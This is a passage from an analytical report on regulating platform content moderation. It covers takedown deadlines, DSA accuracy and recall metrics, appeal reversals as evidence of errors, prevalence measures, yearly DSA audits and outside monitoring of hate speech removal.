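Suppose a platform that wrongly leaves an image up has a 1% chance of paying the full $53,088, which makes the expected penalty about $531. If deleting a lawful image costs the platform $1 in lost goodwill, it saves money by deleting every reported image that has more than about a 0.2% chance of being unlawful. This rough calculation somewhat overstates the incentive to delete, because the act penalises only a failure to "reasonably comply", and a careful review that reached the wrong answer might satisfy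 that standard.

The law firm Latham & Watkins advises platforms to review removal requests in good faith but to err on the side of removal after a valid notice, unless the content is clearly lawful.

In 2020, France's Constitutional Council struck down a law with a 24-hour deadline before it could take effect. The council reasoned that illegality is often not obvious, and that platforms would have to judge content before they could get a court ruling.

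There is little good evidence on how many legal posts platforms remove because of deadlines. The Future of Free Speech project collected comments on Facebook and YouTube in three countries for two weeks in summer 2023, and assessed whether the ones that later disappeared had been legal. Truong and colleagues reproduce the results.

| Country and platform | Comments that disappeared | Legal share of those |
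|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.6% | 99.7% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.5% | 98.9% |
| France, Facebook | 1.2% | 92.1% |
| France, YouTube | 7.2% | 87.5% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.5% | 94.6% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.1% | 94.6% |

These figures can't isolate the effect of a deadline, because the three countries have different laws and different arguments online. Germany was the only one with a NetzDG-style deadline, and it did have the highest share of legal comments among those that disappeared. But a legal comment can still break a platform's rules, and some comments are deleted by the commenters themselves or by the owners of Facebook pages. On YouTube, comments disappeared most often in Germany, as the objection predicts, but on Facebook they disappeared twice as often in France as in Germany.

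People do abuse fast removal. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes a false copyright notice that briefly took down a news article about a marketing firm, though one case can't establish how common such abuse is. Techdirt, a long-standing critic of the DMCA, argues that the law rewards speed over accuracy and leaves the target to get the material back through a slow procedure.

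Comparing removals before and after 19 May 2026 would be more informative. Experts could grade random samples of the images that platforms removed at a victim's request in each period. If the share of wrongful removals rose on platforms covered by the act and stayed the same elsewhere, the deadline would be the likely cause.

### Ways to limit wrongful removals

Users in the EU can appeal, and platforms have reversed about 30% of the decisions that users contested. But an appeal can only restore a post after it has been wrongly removed, which is little help when the post is about a demonstration that took place yesterday. The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't give the person who posted an image a way to contest its removal. Congress could add one that kept the image offline until a reviewer had considered the objection, so that an abuser couldn't restore it just by filing a form.

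Lawmakers can also require accuracy as well as speed, because rewarding speed alone draws effort away from accuracy, as in the multitask argument. Suppose the imaginary platform receives 1,000 notices a day, of which 600 are justified. It can meet any deadline by deleting all 1,000 posts, but then only 60% of its removals are correct. If the law also required 90% of removals to be correct, the platform would have to read the notices. It could still meet both rules by deleting only the most obvious cases and rejecting the rest within the time limit, so the law would also need to limit missed violations.

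A third remedy is to reserve the shortest deadlines for the clearest and most harmful content. NetzDG did part of this by separating obvious from doubtful cases, but it gave an obvious insult with ten readers the same 24 hours as an obvious death threat with a million. A uniform limit can delay urgent work, because a reviewer who wants to avoid breaches will deal with an insult due in one hour before a death threat due in 23. Ofcom chose not to set time limits in its rules for platforms.

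Truong and colleagues suggest that platforms should immediately remove only obvious violations and show doubtful posts to fewer people while they investigate. Limiting a doubtful post's reach would prevent much of the early exposure without deleting the post, and a mistake would be easier to undo. Users may not notice that a platform is limiting their posts, though, so it would have to tell them and finish the investigation within a reasonable time.

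The FTC recommends that platforms store a digital fingerprint of each intimate image they remove and share it with services that pass it on to other platforms, so that platforms can catch exact copies. They can do this quickly with little loss of accuracy. But the first decision to remove an image needs more care when its fingerprint will be shared, because a mistake could remove a lawful image from many platforms at once.

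## Error rates, appeals and prevalence as measures of oversight

A limit on errors, unlike a deadline, works only if somebody re-examines the platform's decisions. An outcome rule therefore has to specify which decisions to check and what standard to apply.

### What the DSA asks platforms to measure

The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation, but it doesn't define accuracy. Under the European Commission's 2024 template, platforms report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each moderation system.

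Very large platforms must also report the figures for each official EU language. A German video with English subtitles counts as German if the speech breaks the rules and as English if the subtitles do. If only the images break the rules, the platform leaves the video out of the language figures.

All of this concerns software, and platforms may add information on the accuracy of their human reviewers but don't have to. A platform whose reviewers approve everything the software suggests could publish the same three figures as one whose reviewers catch half of the software's errors. A rule on human oversight would need the error rate after review, or the shares of the software's wrong and right decisions that reviewers reverse. The closest figure the template requires is the number of complaints that led the platform to change a decision.

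### Why accuracy hides missed violations

Suppose users write a million posts, of which 1,000 break the rules. The software removes 520 of those and 22 innocent posts.

- Accuracy is the share of all posts it judged correctly: (520 + 998,978) ÷ 1,000,000 = 99.95%.
- Precision is 520 ÷ 542 = 96%.
- Recall is 520 ÷ 1,000 = 52%.

Software that removed nothing would be 99.9% accurate, so catching 520 violations adds only 0.05 percentage points.

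Wei and colleagues produced the same effect with real comments. They built a crude filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites. Human graders had labelled 5.9% of these comments toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate, but it found only a third of the toxic comments, and about four in ten of its removals were wrong.

A company can also make wrongful removals look rare by dividing them by everything users post. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that about one in ten removals on Facebook and Instagram was a mistake, and that those mistakes came to less than one in 1,000 of all posts. Both figures are true, but only the first measures how likely Meta was to be wrong when it removed a post.

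Improving either precision or recall usually worsens the other. Most classifiers give each post a score, and the platform removes posts that score above a threshold it chooses. With a higher threshold, the platform wrongly removes fewer posts but misses more violations. Wei and colleagues note that combining precision and recall into one score would hide whether a platform removes too much or too little.

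### What platforms reported for late 2025

*Disarranged Harmonization* collects the overall scores that platforms reported for the second half of 2025. The first three columns of figures below show these scores, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% or less |
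| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.998 | 0.9865 | About 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | About 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.977 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | About 59% |

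The calculation works because the three scores are linked. Let *A*, *P* and *R* be accuracy, precision and recall, and let *v* be the share of tested items that broke the rules. For every violation in the test, the software misses 1 − *R* violations and wrongly removes *R*(1 − *P*)/*P* innocent items, so

1 − *A* = *v* × [(1 − *R*) + *R*(1 − *P*)/*P*]

For YouTube's user content, the left side is 0.0108 and the bracket is 0.9987, so *v* is about 1.1%. Software that removed nothing would have had the same accuracy, 98.92%.

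On TikTok, X and Pinterest, most of the tested items seem to have been violations. An ordinary sample of posts would not contain so many, so these platforms probably tested their software on posts that had already been flagged. Unflagged violations would then not count as misses, and TikTok's recall of 0.938 would be a poor measure of how much of the illegal content on TikTok the company finds. Facebook's figures fit a sample much closer to everything users post, so its recall of 0.52 may reflect a harder test rather than worse moderation.

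Snapchat's scores can't all have been calculated on the same items, because precision and recall that high would mean accuracy of at least 0.88. Snap may have averaged several systems in different ways. If other platforms did the same, the last column is only a rough guide for them too. The figures can also change after publication. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report* (2026), for example, is a second version, released on 1 April, about a month after the first.

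YouTube's recall for user content is harder to explain. Perhaps YouTube tested a narrow system against every violation on the site, including those that other systems are meant to catch.

On these figures, TikTok would meet a legal minimum of 0.9 for recall and Facebook would not. Facebook could then comply by switching to an easier test. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) notes that the common template makes the volume of decisions easy to compare across platforms. The error rates will not be comparable until the Commission also prescribes the sample on which platforms measure them.

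Coverage by language was patchy. Facebook and Instagram gave scores for all 24 official languages, and X gave them for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave scores by country, and Pinterest did neither. *Disarranged Harmonization* is inconsistent about LinkedIn. It first says that LinkedIn gave scores for 22 languages, but later criticises it for reporting by country. The first account is more likely to be correct, because the paper also says that three platforms reported by country, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube account for all three.

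Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of posts. A score for Belgium combines Dutch, French and German, so it can't show whether the software fails in one of those languages. The European Commission lists a further round of reports from August 2026.

### Sampling what the platform left up

Recall is harder to estimate than precision, because graders have to search for missed violations among the posts that the platform left up. If *p* is the share of those posts that break the rules, then

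recall = correct removals ÷ (correct removals + *p* × posts left up)

The simplest way to estimate *p* is to grade a random sample of visible posts. To get within 20% of the true value with 95% confidence, the sample needs about

*n* = 96 × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

posts, where 96 is (1.96 ÷ 0.2)². Wei and colleagues calculate that this means 865 posts if one in ten breaks the rules, 9,508 if one in 100 does, and 95,941 if one in 1,000 does.

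In the example with a million posts, 480 violations remain among 999,458 visible posts, or 0.048%. Graders would have to read about 200,000 posts, which would take nearly 6,700 hours at two minutes each, and the estimate of recall could still fall anywhere between 47% and 58%. For a harm that occurs once in a million posts, such as a credible plan for an attack, the sample would have to contain 96 million posts. Finding no violations in a smaller sample would prove little, just as 300 operations without a death don't prove that surgery is safe.

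Sampling is hardest in small languages because the sample size needed depends on how rare violations are and hardly at all on how many people speak the language. A Hungarian sample needs about as many graded posts as an English one, but the imaginary platform has only five people who can grade posts in Hungarian.

Stratified sampling reduces the work. A classifier first sorts the visible posts into groups by how suspicious they look. Graders then take a random sample from each group, and the platform weights each group's result by its size. Suppose the most suspicious 10,000 posts contain 400 of the 480 missed violations, and the other 990,000 contain 80. The estimate is then

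*p* = (0.01 × 4%) + (0.99 × 0.008%) = 0.048%

With the best division of effort, graders would need about 49,000 posts instead of 200,000 for the same precision. About 40,000 of those would come from the unsuspicious group, where graders could expect to find about three violations. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people still decide whether each sampled post breaks the rules.

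The savings were smaller in practice. In simulations with the news-site comments, Wei and colleagues saved up to half of the grading. They then applied the method to personal attacks in six Reddit communities in December 2022, grading 400 comments from each, and estimated that stratification would save between 15% and 42%.

The Reddit results also include outsiders' estimates of recall. Moderators had removed at most 10% of the personal attacks in the politics community, 13% in AskReddit and 84% in a community for legal advice. These are upper limits because Wei and colleagues could not see the deleted comments and assumed that every one was a personal attack. That assumption probably inflates the figure for the legal advice community, whose moderators also delete many off-topic comments.

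Personal attacks are common, though. Even in the legal advice community, they made up 1.5% of visible comments, about 30 times the rate in the example. The method makes a recall requirement practical for common violations in widely spoken languages, but nobody can measure recall for terrorist threats in Maltese, even if a law required it.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company had begun using AI to help measure how much rule-breaking content is on its services. This would make much larger samples affordable, but Wei and colleagues warn that replacing human graders with classifiers biases the estimate, because a classifier that makes the same errors as the moderation software will label the content it missed as harmless. People would have to keep checking a sample of the AI's labels, especially in languages where the AI is less accurate.

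### Reversed appeals as a minimum count of mistakes

Platforms already have one record of their own errors, the removals they reversed after users appealed. People who appeal aren't typical of everyone whose posts a platform removes, so the record is a poor basis for estimating the error rate. Agarwal and colleagues show that it can still prove a platform has missed a target.

Let *D* be the number of removals in a defined group, such as automated removals of English hate speech in March. Let *F* be the number of those that were wrong and *R* the number that the platform reversed on appeal. If every reversal admits a real mistake, the reversed removals are some of the wrongful ones, so *F* is at least *R*. Some reversals may themselves be mistakes. If their share is *ε*, then

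*F* ≥ (1 − *ε*) × *R*

A platform with an error budget *b* has therefore exceeded it whenever

(1 − *ε*) × *R* ÷ *D* > *b*

Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a platform that promises to get no more than 3% of its removals wrong, then makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 of them, or 4.7%. The platform has broken its promise unless more than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistaken (1 − (0.03 ÷ 0.047)), and it would be embarrassing for the platform to argue that they were.

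It doesn't matter who appeals, because if most people whose posts were wrongly removed never complain, the true number of errors is higher than *R* and the platform is further over its budget. The breach can also be established before the last appeal, since the total can only grow. In the example, it would be certain after about 64% of the eventual reversals had come in, assuming that few of them were mistaken.

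The argument requires that each reversal concern a removal in the group and that the platform count it only once. A log of restored posts may also contain posts that the platform removed in an earlier month or restored in bulk after a software fault. Agarwal and colleagues think a mismatch of this kind is the most likely reason for an apparent breach.

The second reviewer must also have applied the same rule to the same evidence as the first. If a platform restores a post because it is in doubt, or because the user has explained the context, it has not admitted that the original decision was wrong. Finally, the budget must apply to that particular group of removals, and the platform must have set it before seeing the results.

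Confirmed user reports set an upper limit on recall in the same way. Suppose a platform correctly removes a million posts and later removes another 140,000 that it had left up until users reported them. Its recall was then at most 1,000,000 ÷ 1,140,000, or 88%, so it could not have met a target of 95%. This calculation is more fragile, because the limit will be too low if the million leaves out correct removals of that kind of content by any team or system.

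### What few reversals leave open

Reversals can be rare even when moderation is bad, because users may not know that they can appeal, or the platform may reject nearly every appeal. If users can appeal only 2% of removals, reversals can never exceed 2% of removals, so the check can't show that a platform has exceeded an error budget of 3%, however bad its decisions are. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to label such results uninformative instead of reporting that they found no problem.

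A platform can also pass by granting fewer appeals. The table compares two invented platforms that make exactly the same number of mistakes.

| | Hard to appeal | Easy to appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Appeals | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| Reversals | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Overturn rate | 50% | 20% |
| Proven minimum error rate | 2% | 4% |

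The platform with easy appeals looks better when judged by its overturn rate but worse when judged by its number of reversals. It would be the only one to exceed a budget of 3%, even though it has corrected twice as many errors. A law that used this check would need firm rules on access to appeals, or it would reward platforms for obstructing them.

Comparing reversals with an audit can catch a bad audit but can't detect bad moderation. Suppose an auditor grades a sample and concludes with 95% confidence that at most 4% of removals were wrong, but the platform has already reversed 4.7% of all removals. Either the audit or the bookkeeping is wrong. Genuine reversals can't outnumber wrongful removals, so if the bookkeeping is right, the auditor's limit must be too low, which happens by chance in at most 5% of audits. If moderation got worse and the auditor noticed, the limit would rise too,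 and the comparison would show no conflict.

Agarwal and colleagues present the method as theory, without results from any platform, although they work at Meta, which would have the records to try it. But they are unusually frank about how a company could defeat the check, and their arithmetic holds whether or not readers trust them.

### A budget that nobody has to declare

The DSA doesn't require platforms to set an error target in advance, so there is usually nothing to check their results against. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of removals worldwide at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of the year, which means that roughly one removal in 11 or 12 was wrong. By its own figures, Meta would have missed a 95% target, but it had set no such target under the DSA.

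Because the act defines accuracy loosely, a platform could either grade a sample of its removals or report the share of decisions that users had not successfully appealed. The second method takes almost no work, and the platform's score improves whenever it rejects more appeals. Comparing that score with the number of reversals would not verify it, since both come from the same record. A platform could also describe its accuracy only in words, although the template now asks for numbers and a method.

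Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms declare a target for precision and recall in each defined group and publish it alongside the results. They concede that a sensible company would choose a target it was sure to meet. They would therefore require platforms to publish the target their managers use internally and the reason for any change to it. Regulators would still have to find out what the internal target was, and managers could lower it too. Even so, a platform that announced a target allowing 20% wrongful removals would have to defend it in public, which it doesn't have to do now.

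Separate targets for every rule, language and service would number in the thousands. A regulator could start with the large groups, which have enough reversals for the check to work, but that would again leave out small languages.

### Appeals inside and outside the platform

Platforms have reversed 30% of contested decisions, almost 50 million in total, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). These figures combine many platforms, rules and languages, so they can't show whether any one platform is doing badly. The 30% also can't be taken as the error rate for all decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case.

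Users can also take a dispute to an independent settlement body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Platforms had presumably already upheld many of these decisions after an internal complaint, which suggests that they reject some valid appeals and that the number of decisions they reverse themselves understates their errors.

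The 52% figure calls for some caution, because only very determined users take a dispute this far and the settlement bodies depend on platforms to send them the disputed posts. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, said that YouTube had sent it no content, so it could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes, according to an AFP article carried by SpaceDaily. A platform that withholds posts can keep its mistakes out of the statistics. The law could remove that advantage by counting such cases as losses for the platform.

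### Prevalence and the audience that removal spares

Precision, recall and reversals count decisions, but users care more about what they see. A missed threat that a million people read does more harm than one that nobody opened. Prevalence reflects this difference better if the platform measures it in views. Meta, for example, samples content that people have seen and labels it to estimate how much broke its rules.

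On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta says it did this by using large language models to find posts that its older systems had missed. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%. Meta attributes the increase to world events.

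If both explanations are right, a legal ceiling of 0.18% on violent content would have penalised Meta for a war or a disaster. A regulator could allow for such events by comparing platforms with one another, since the same news reaches all of them. The comparison would work only if the platforms defined and sampled violent content in the same way.

Measured prevalence also changes when graders label samples differently. On Instagram, the reported prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta thinks the increase came from better training for its graders, so users may have seen no more nudity than before. Reported bedsores in California's hospitals also rose, probably because nurses had learned to spot them. A fixed ceiling on prevalence would have given Meta a reason to leave its graders badly trained.

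A platform can find nearly every violation and still spare users very little if it finds them late. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called prevented dissemination:

prevented dissemination = 1 − (engagement before removal ÷ engagement the post would have had in the end)

Researchers at Northeastern University followed 2.6 million Facebook posts from 17,504 news and entertainment pages in English, Ukrainian and Russian for six weeks in summer 2023, checking them every two or six hours. Nobody can observe how much engagement a removed post would have received had it stayed up, so they trained a model to predict it. According to the university's *Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research*, removal prevented only 24% to 30% of the engagement predicted for those posts. Half of a typical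 post's engagement came within three hours of posting.

Most of the removed posts were spam, so the result may not hold for threats or hate speech. Likes, shares and comments are also only a stand-in for views. Because the researchers checked at intervals, they may have missed posts that Facebook took down almost at once, which would make its moderation look slower than it was.

Still, the measure can reverse a comparison based on recall. Suppose the violating posts each platform misses are about as popular as the ones it finds. A platform that finds 90% of violations but prevents only 27% of the engagement those posts would have received spares users about 24% of the total (0.9 × 27%). Another that finds half of violations but prevents 80% of the engagement with them spares users 40%.

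The DSA template requires platforms to report a measure of exposure and, where applicable, an estimate of how many views illegal or rule-breaking posts receive on average before the platform acts. This estimate is easier to check than prevented dissemination, which a platform could raise by predicting larger audiences for the posts it removes. The average can still mislead, because a few posts that went viral before the platform acted could account for most of the harm. In Edelson's data, the most popular 1% of English posts received 58% of all engagement.

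### Who decides what counts as an error

All of these measures need a standard for which posts should have been removed. Platforms mostly use their own rules, under which they also make nearly all of their moderation decisions.

Platforms' own rules are easier to grade against than a country's hate speech law. Wei and colleagues point out that platforms have already turned their rules into instructions for graders, whereas someone would first have to translate the law into guidelines that people without legal training could apply. But a platform can improve its figures by narrowing its rules. A regulator could guard against this by requiring platforms that change their rules to grade one fixed sample under both the old and new versions.

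Measuring errors against the law would prevent such redefinition, but definitions of illegal speech differ between EU countries, and lawyers disagree about hard cases. This measure would also ignore lawful material, such as bullying and spam, that users reasonably expect a platform to remove.

Graders make mistakes under either standard, and those mistakes distort the results more when violations are rare. In the example with a million posts, suppose graders wrongly label one in every 1,000 acceptable posts as a violation. They would count about 1,000 false violations in addition to the 480 real ones that the software missed, and measured recall would fall from 52% to 26%.

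Having several people grade each post removes some of these mistakes, but it doesn't help if they all learned the same misreading of a rule. Agarwal and colleagues observe that when the software, the appeal reviewers and the auditors share a misunderstanding, precision looks high and reversals stay low. If Meta's graders and software both mistook a Hungarian idiom for a threat, every measure in this section that relies on those graders would count removing a post that used it as correct. Graders the platform doesn't train or pay would be more likely to notice the mistake.

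Graders will still disagree about some posts because the posts are ambiguous, as the native speakers did in the hate speech study. If two competent graders disagree about 10% of a platform's removals, and the law allows only 2% of removals to be wrong, compliance would depend largely on which graders the regulator hired.

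## Audits and outside tests of moderation

Platforms supply most of the figures on moderators and errors, so regulators need a way to check them. The DSA's main check is a yearly audit. Researchers also compare the platforms' disclosures with one another, and some organisations test moderation without using the platforms' data.

### The yearly audit

Article 37 of the DSA requires each very large platform to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor assesses whether the platform met its duties under the act, including the duty to publish staffing and accuracy figures, and whether it kept any promises it made under EU codes of conduct. Auditors must not have sold the platform other services in the previous year. They also may not accept a fee that depends on the result or audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years.

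The auditor must reach "reasonable assurance", an accounting term for having enough evidence to state that the platform complied in all material respects. Under the weaker standard of "limited assurance", an auditor states only that nothing it saw suggested a breach. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examines the first 19 audits, from 2024, and argues that reasonable assurance is almost impossible to apply because the EU has never defined what counts as materially correct in this field. Most auditors used ISAE 3000, a general standard for checking non-financial information, which covers how to plan an audit and collect evidence but not how many moderators are enough.

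For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions. "Positive" means that the platform complied, "positive with comments" means that it complied but could improve, and "negative" means that it did not comply. An auditor without enough evidence can decline to reach a conclusion. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so the overall opinion does not show how many duties a platform failed.

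The overall opinion can mislead in other ways too. In *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), the accounting firm BDO gave X a negative opinion because the European Commission was investigating ten of the duties and BDO felt unable to judge them. Without those ten, the opinion would have been positive with comments. Auditors can also reach favourable conclusions when there is nothing to test. BDO gave X "positive with comments" on its duty to hand over data to regulators, although it found no requests to examine. In 2024 Wikipedia's auditor found the site compliant with a rule on report templates that did not yet exist.

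Audit results improved in the second year. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026), a Compact article by staff of KPMG, which itself audits platforms, reports that the share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Platforms may have complied better, or auditors may have become easier to satisfy. KPMG (2026) still found weaknesses in content moderation and transparency reporting.

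### How auditors checked staffing, languages and accuracy

In the 2024 audits, nine of 17 platforms fully complied with Article 42(2), which requires them to report moderators and accuracy by language. The table shows what auditors did or found in some of the other cases and in two audits from 2025.

| Platform and auditor | Year | What the auditor did or found | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, FTI Consulting | 2024 | X declined a live discussion of its moderators' qualifications and language skills | Not compliant |
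| X, BDO | 2025 | Asked X's staff, then checked that the published report contained the required figures | Positive |
| YouTube, EY | 2024 | No accuracy figures by language, and inconsistencies between reports | Partly compliant |
| YouTube, EY | 2025 | Recommended that future reports give figures by language | Positive with comments |
| Facebook and Instagram, EY | 2024 | No accuracy figures by language; Meta admitted miscalculating its moderator numbers | Partly compliant |
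| LinkedIn, Deloitte | 2024 | No written record of how LinkedIn prepared its figures | Inconclusive |
| Booking.com, Deloitte | 2024 | No qualifications, and no accuracy figures for five languages, so Deloitte stopped testing | Not compliant |

BDO lists five steps for this article. It questioned X's staff about the figures, looked in X's published report for the number of moderators in each language, their qualifications and training, and the accuracy indicators, and checked that the report was in an official EU language. None of these steps involved checking the figures against payroll records or reassessing moderation decisions, so BDO would have reached the same conclusion if X had doubled every number in its report.

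BDO also concluded that X had published accuracy indicators for each official EU language. X's next report, on the second half of 2025, gave them for only seven. X may have cut its coverage after the audit, or BDO may have counted only the languages in which X moderates.

BDO's check on resources was similarly thin. Article 41 requires a platform's management to ensure adequate resources for handling systemic risks. BDO interviewed staff, examined evidence that the board had discussed risks, and inspected what appears, in the redacted text, to be a list of people and their titles. It concluded that X had allocated resources, but that doesn't show whether they were adequate.

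X's improvement is harder to interpret because the company changed auditors. FTI found X non-compliant with nine duties in 2024, and X then hired BDO. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) criticises X for replacing a relatively critical auditor instead of acting on its recommendations. X may also have published a better report in the meantime. The ten-year limit stops an auditor from staying too long, but a platform can still drop one after a bad result.

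YouTube's audits show that a recommendation can have little effect. In 2024, EY objected to the lack of figures by language. A year later, it found that YouTube complied in all material respects but recommended reporting by language once the Commission's new template took effect. In its published response, Google (2025) promised to consider changes "to the extent necessary and appropriate". YouTube's first report under the template gave its accuracy scores by country rather than by language.

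Meta's miscalculations affected its moderator numbers in both October 2023 and April 2024. The spring 2024 figures for each language may therefore be wrong, and no one had to check them before Meta published them.

In the most informative test of the first round of audits, Deloitte applied Zalando's own methods to the online shop's internal data and got different numbers from those in its transparency report. Repeating a calculation can reveal errors that an auditor would miss by only checking that the report includes a number. Deloitte still depended on Zalando's data being complete.

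### Platforms that set their own benchmarks

An auditor has to decide how large an error must be to matter. In the Google audits, EY's threshold was an error of more than 5%, or a control that failed for more than 5% of the period. At the imaginary platform, 5% of the 500 reviewers is 25 people. If an auditor applied the threshold only to the total, the platform could report five Hungarian reviewers who did not exist and stay within the threshold, because the total would be off by 1%.

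Where the law uses words such as "timely", auditors often use the platform's own benchmark. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) points to benchmarks of this kind that platforms disclosed. YouTube, for example, aimed to send each record of a moderation decision to the EU's public database within four days. EY found in 2024 that YouTube missed this goal for 14% of the records. A platform with a goal of four weeks might have passed with slower reporting.

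The EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech became part of the DSA framework in January 2025, and its first audits show how much the results depend on the auditor's method. BDO gave X a positive conclusion after confirming that performance indicators and information on hate speech moderation existed. EY gave YouTube a negative conclusion on one commitment because YouTube had handled two notices from trusted flaggers, organisations whose notices get priority, more slowly than its own benchmark allowed. YouTube got the worse result, but EY had tested how it handled notices, whereas BDO's stated procedure did not require X to have handled any notice well.

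Auditors also need much help from the companies they audit. Meta (2024) had more than 40 people spend over 20,000 hours on its first audit, producing documents, answering requests and meeting the auditor. Outsiders can't find their way around Meta's systems alone, but an auditor who sees only the systems and records that the company presents may miss others. Zornetta found limited evidence of independent testing in the first round of audits, and few auditors systematically compared the transparency reports with the public database.

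### Comparing reports with 630 million records

The DSA makes that comparison possible because it requires platforms to publish totals of their decisions in transparency reports and to send a record of each decision, without the post itself, to the public database. The European Commission has aligned the categories in the two systems, so the totals should now largely agree.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* compares the two for the second half of 2025, using all 630 million records from eight platforms. The table covers actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules. The last column gives the total number of records each platform sent, whatever the reason for the decision.

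| Platform | Actions in its report | Matching records | All its records |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, without advertisements | 29.95 million | 0.17 million | At most 2.9 million |
| Snapchat | 19.79 million | 0.69 million | 2.45 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.01 million | 0.15 million | 0.18 million |
| Facebook | 171.81 million | 183.87 million | 184.06 million |

YouTube reported about 176 times as many actions as the database contains for it. Platforms may have categorised some decisions differently in the database and in their reports. Snapchat, for instance, attributed 1.76 million database records to notices of illegal content but reported only 2,961 such actions. Different categories can't explain the whole gap, because Snapchat's database records across all categories total only an eighth of the actions in its report.

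X reported taking 20.9 million actions on its own initiative but sent about 220,000 records to the database. Since the database opened, X has sent records only on illegal content. Yet FTI found X fully compliant with its duty to submit records in 2024, and BDO did not give it a negative conclusion on that duty in 2025. Zornetta notes that FTI also missed a mismatch in X's data on automation. X had reported 19,828 automated actions under its own rules, but none of its records in the database listed any use of automation.

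The platforms' records and reports also differ on whether a person took part in a decision. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no records as fully automated. Pinterest's records described 99% of its decisions as partly automated, while its report attributed most of them to software alone. A regulator enforcing a rule on human review could not tell from these figures how many decisions people had reviewed.

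User numbers can be unreliable too. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. If a law required one Dutch-speaking moderator for every 100,000 users, YouTube would need 470 by its own count, but only about 180 if every resident used it and was counted once.

Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, check Instagram's disclosures for inconsistencies within a report, between a report and other sources, and from one report to the next. Instagram's third report listed 18.0 million account terminations, but the database held only 12.6 million for the same period. The fourth report listed 18.5 million, while the database held 23.7 million. A constant difference in definitions would not normally produce gaps in both directions.

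The staffing figures in those reports also changed sharply. Meta listed 5,400 reviewers worldwide whose work does not depend on language, then 2,500, then 4,600. Sekwenz and colleagues found no explanation. Meta may have moved thousands of people between teams and back, or changed how it classified them.

These comparisons take little work and need no cooperation from the platform. A mismatch doesn't show which figure is right, but it gives an auditor good reason to ask for the underlying records. A match is weak evidence that the figures are accurate, because the platform may have left a decision out of both its report and the database, or used the same faulty count for both.

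### Sending notices and counting the answers

Outsiders can test moderation without relying on the platform's figures by reporting illegal posts and recording what happens. The EU began testing platforms this way after Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed its first hate speech code in 2016. In each monitoring round, organisations from many EU countries spent several weeks sending notices about posts they considered illegal hate speech. They recorded whether the platform reviewed each notice within 24 hours and whether it removed the post, and the Commission published the results.

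| Results published | Notices | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 600 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 2,575 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 2,982 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 4,392 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 4,364 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 4,543 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 3,634 | 64% | 64% |

Platforms became much faster in the first few years, when the code was voluntary and carried no fines. Public comparison may have encouraged them, although Germany's law with a 24-hour deadline took effect in the same period. The decline after 2020 would have been hard to see in the platforms' own reports, which used different formats and categories. Such reports are still a poor substitute for outside tests. INACH, a network of organisations that combat online hate, notes that X's report of April 2025 doesn't meaningfully connect the hate speech notices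 it received with the posts it removed.

Under the 2025 version of the code, platforms aim to review at least two thirds of the monitors' notices within 24 hours. This target, like the removal deadlines, covers only speed. As a group, the platforms would have met it in four of the seven earlier rounds, but not in the last one.

The removal rate shows how often platforms agreed with the organisations, which can be wrong about what is illegal, so it doesn't measure accuracy either. A platform that deleted everything anyone reported would score 100%. The monitors could detect this by also reporting some lawful posts. But the DSA lets platforms suspend people who often send unfounded notices, so such a test would probably need a regulator's approval.

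Monitors send few notices in small countries. If they had spread the 3,634 notices of 2022 evenly over 20 countries and five platforms, each platform would have received about 36 per country. A removal rate of 64% based on 36 notices has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so a platform's results in Hungary could change a great deal between rounds by chance.

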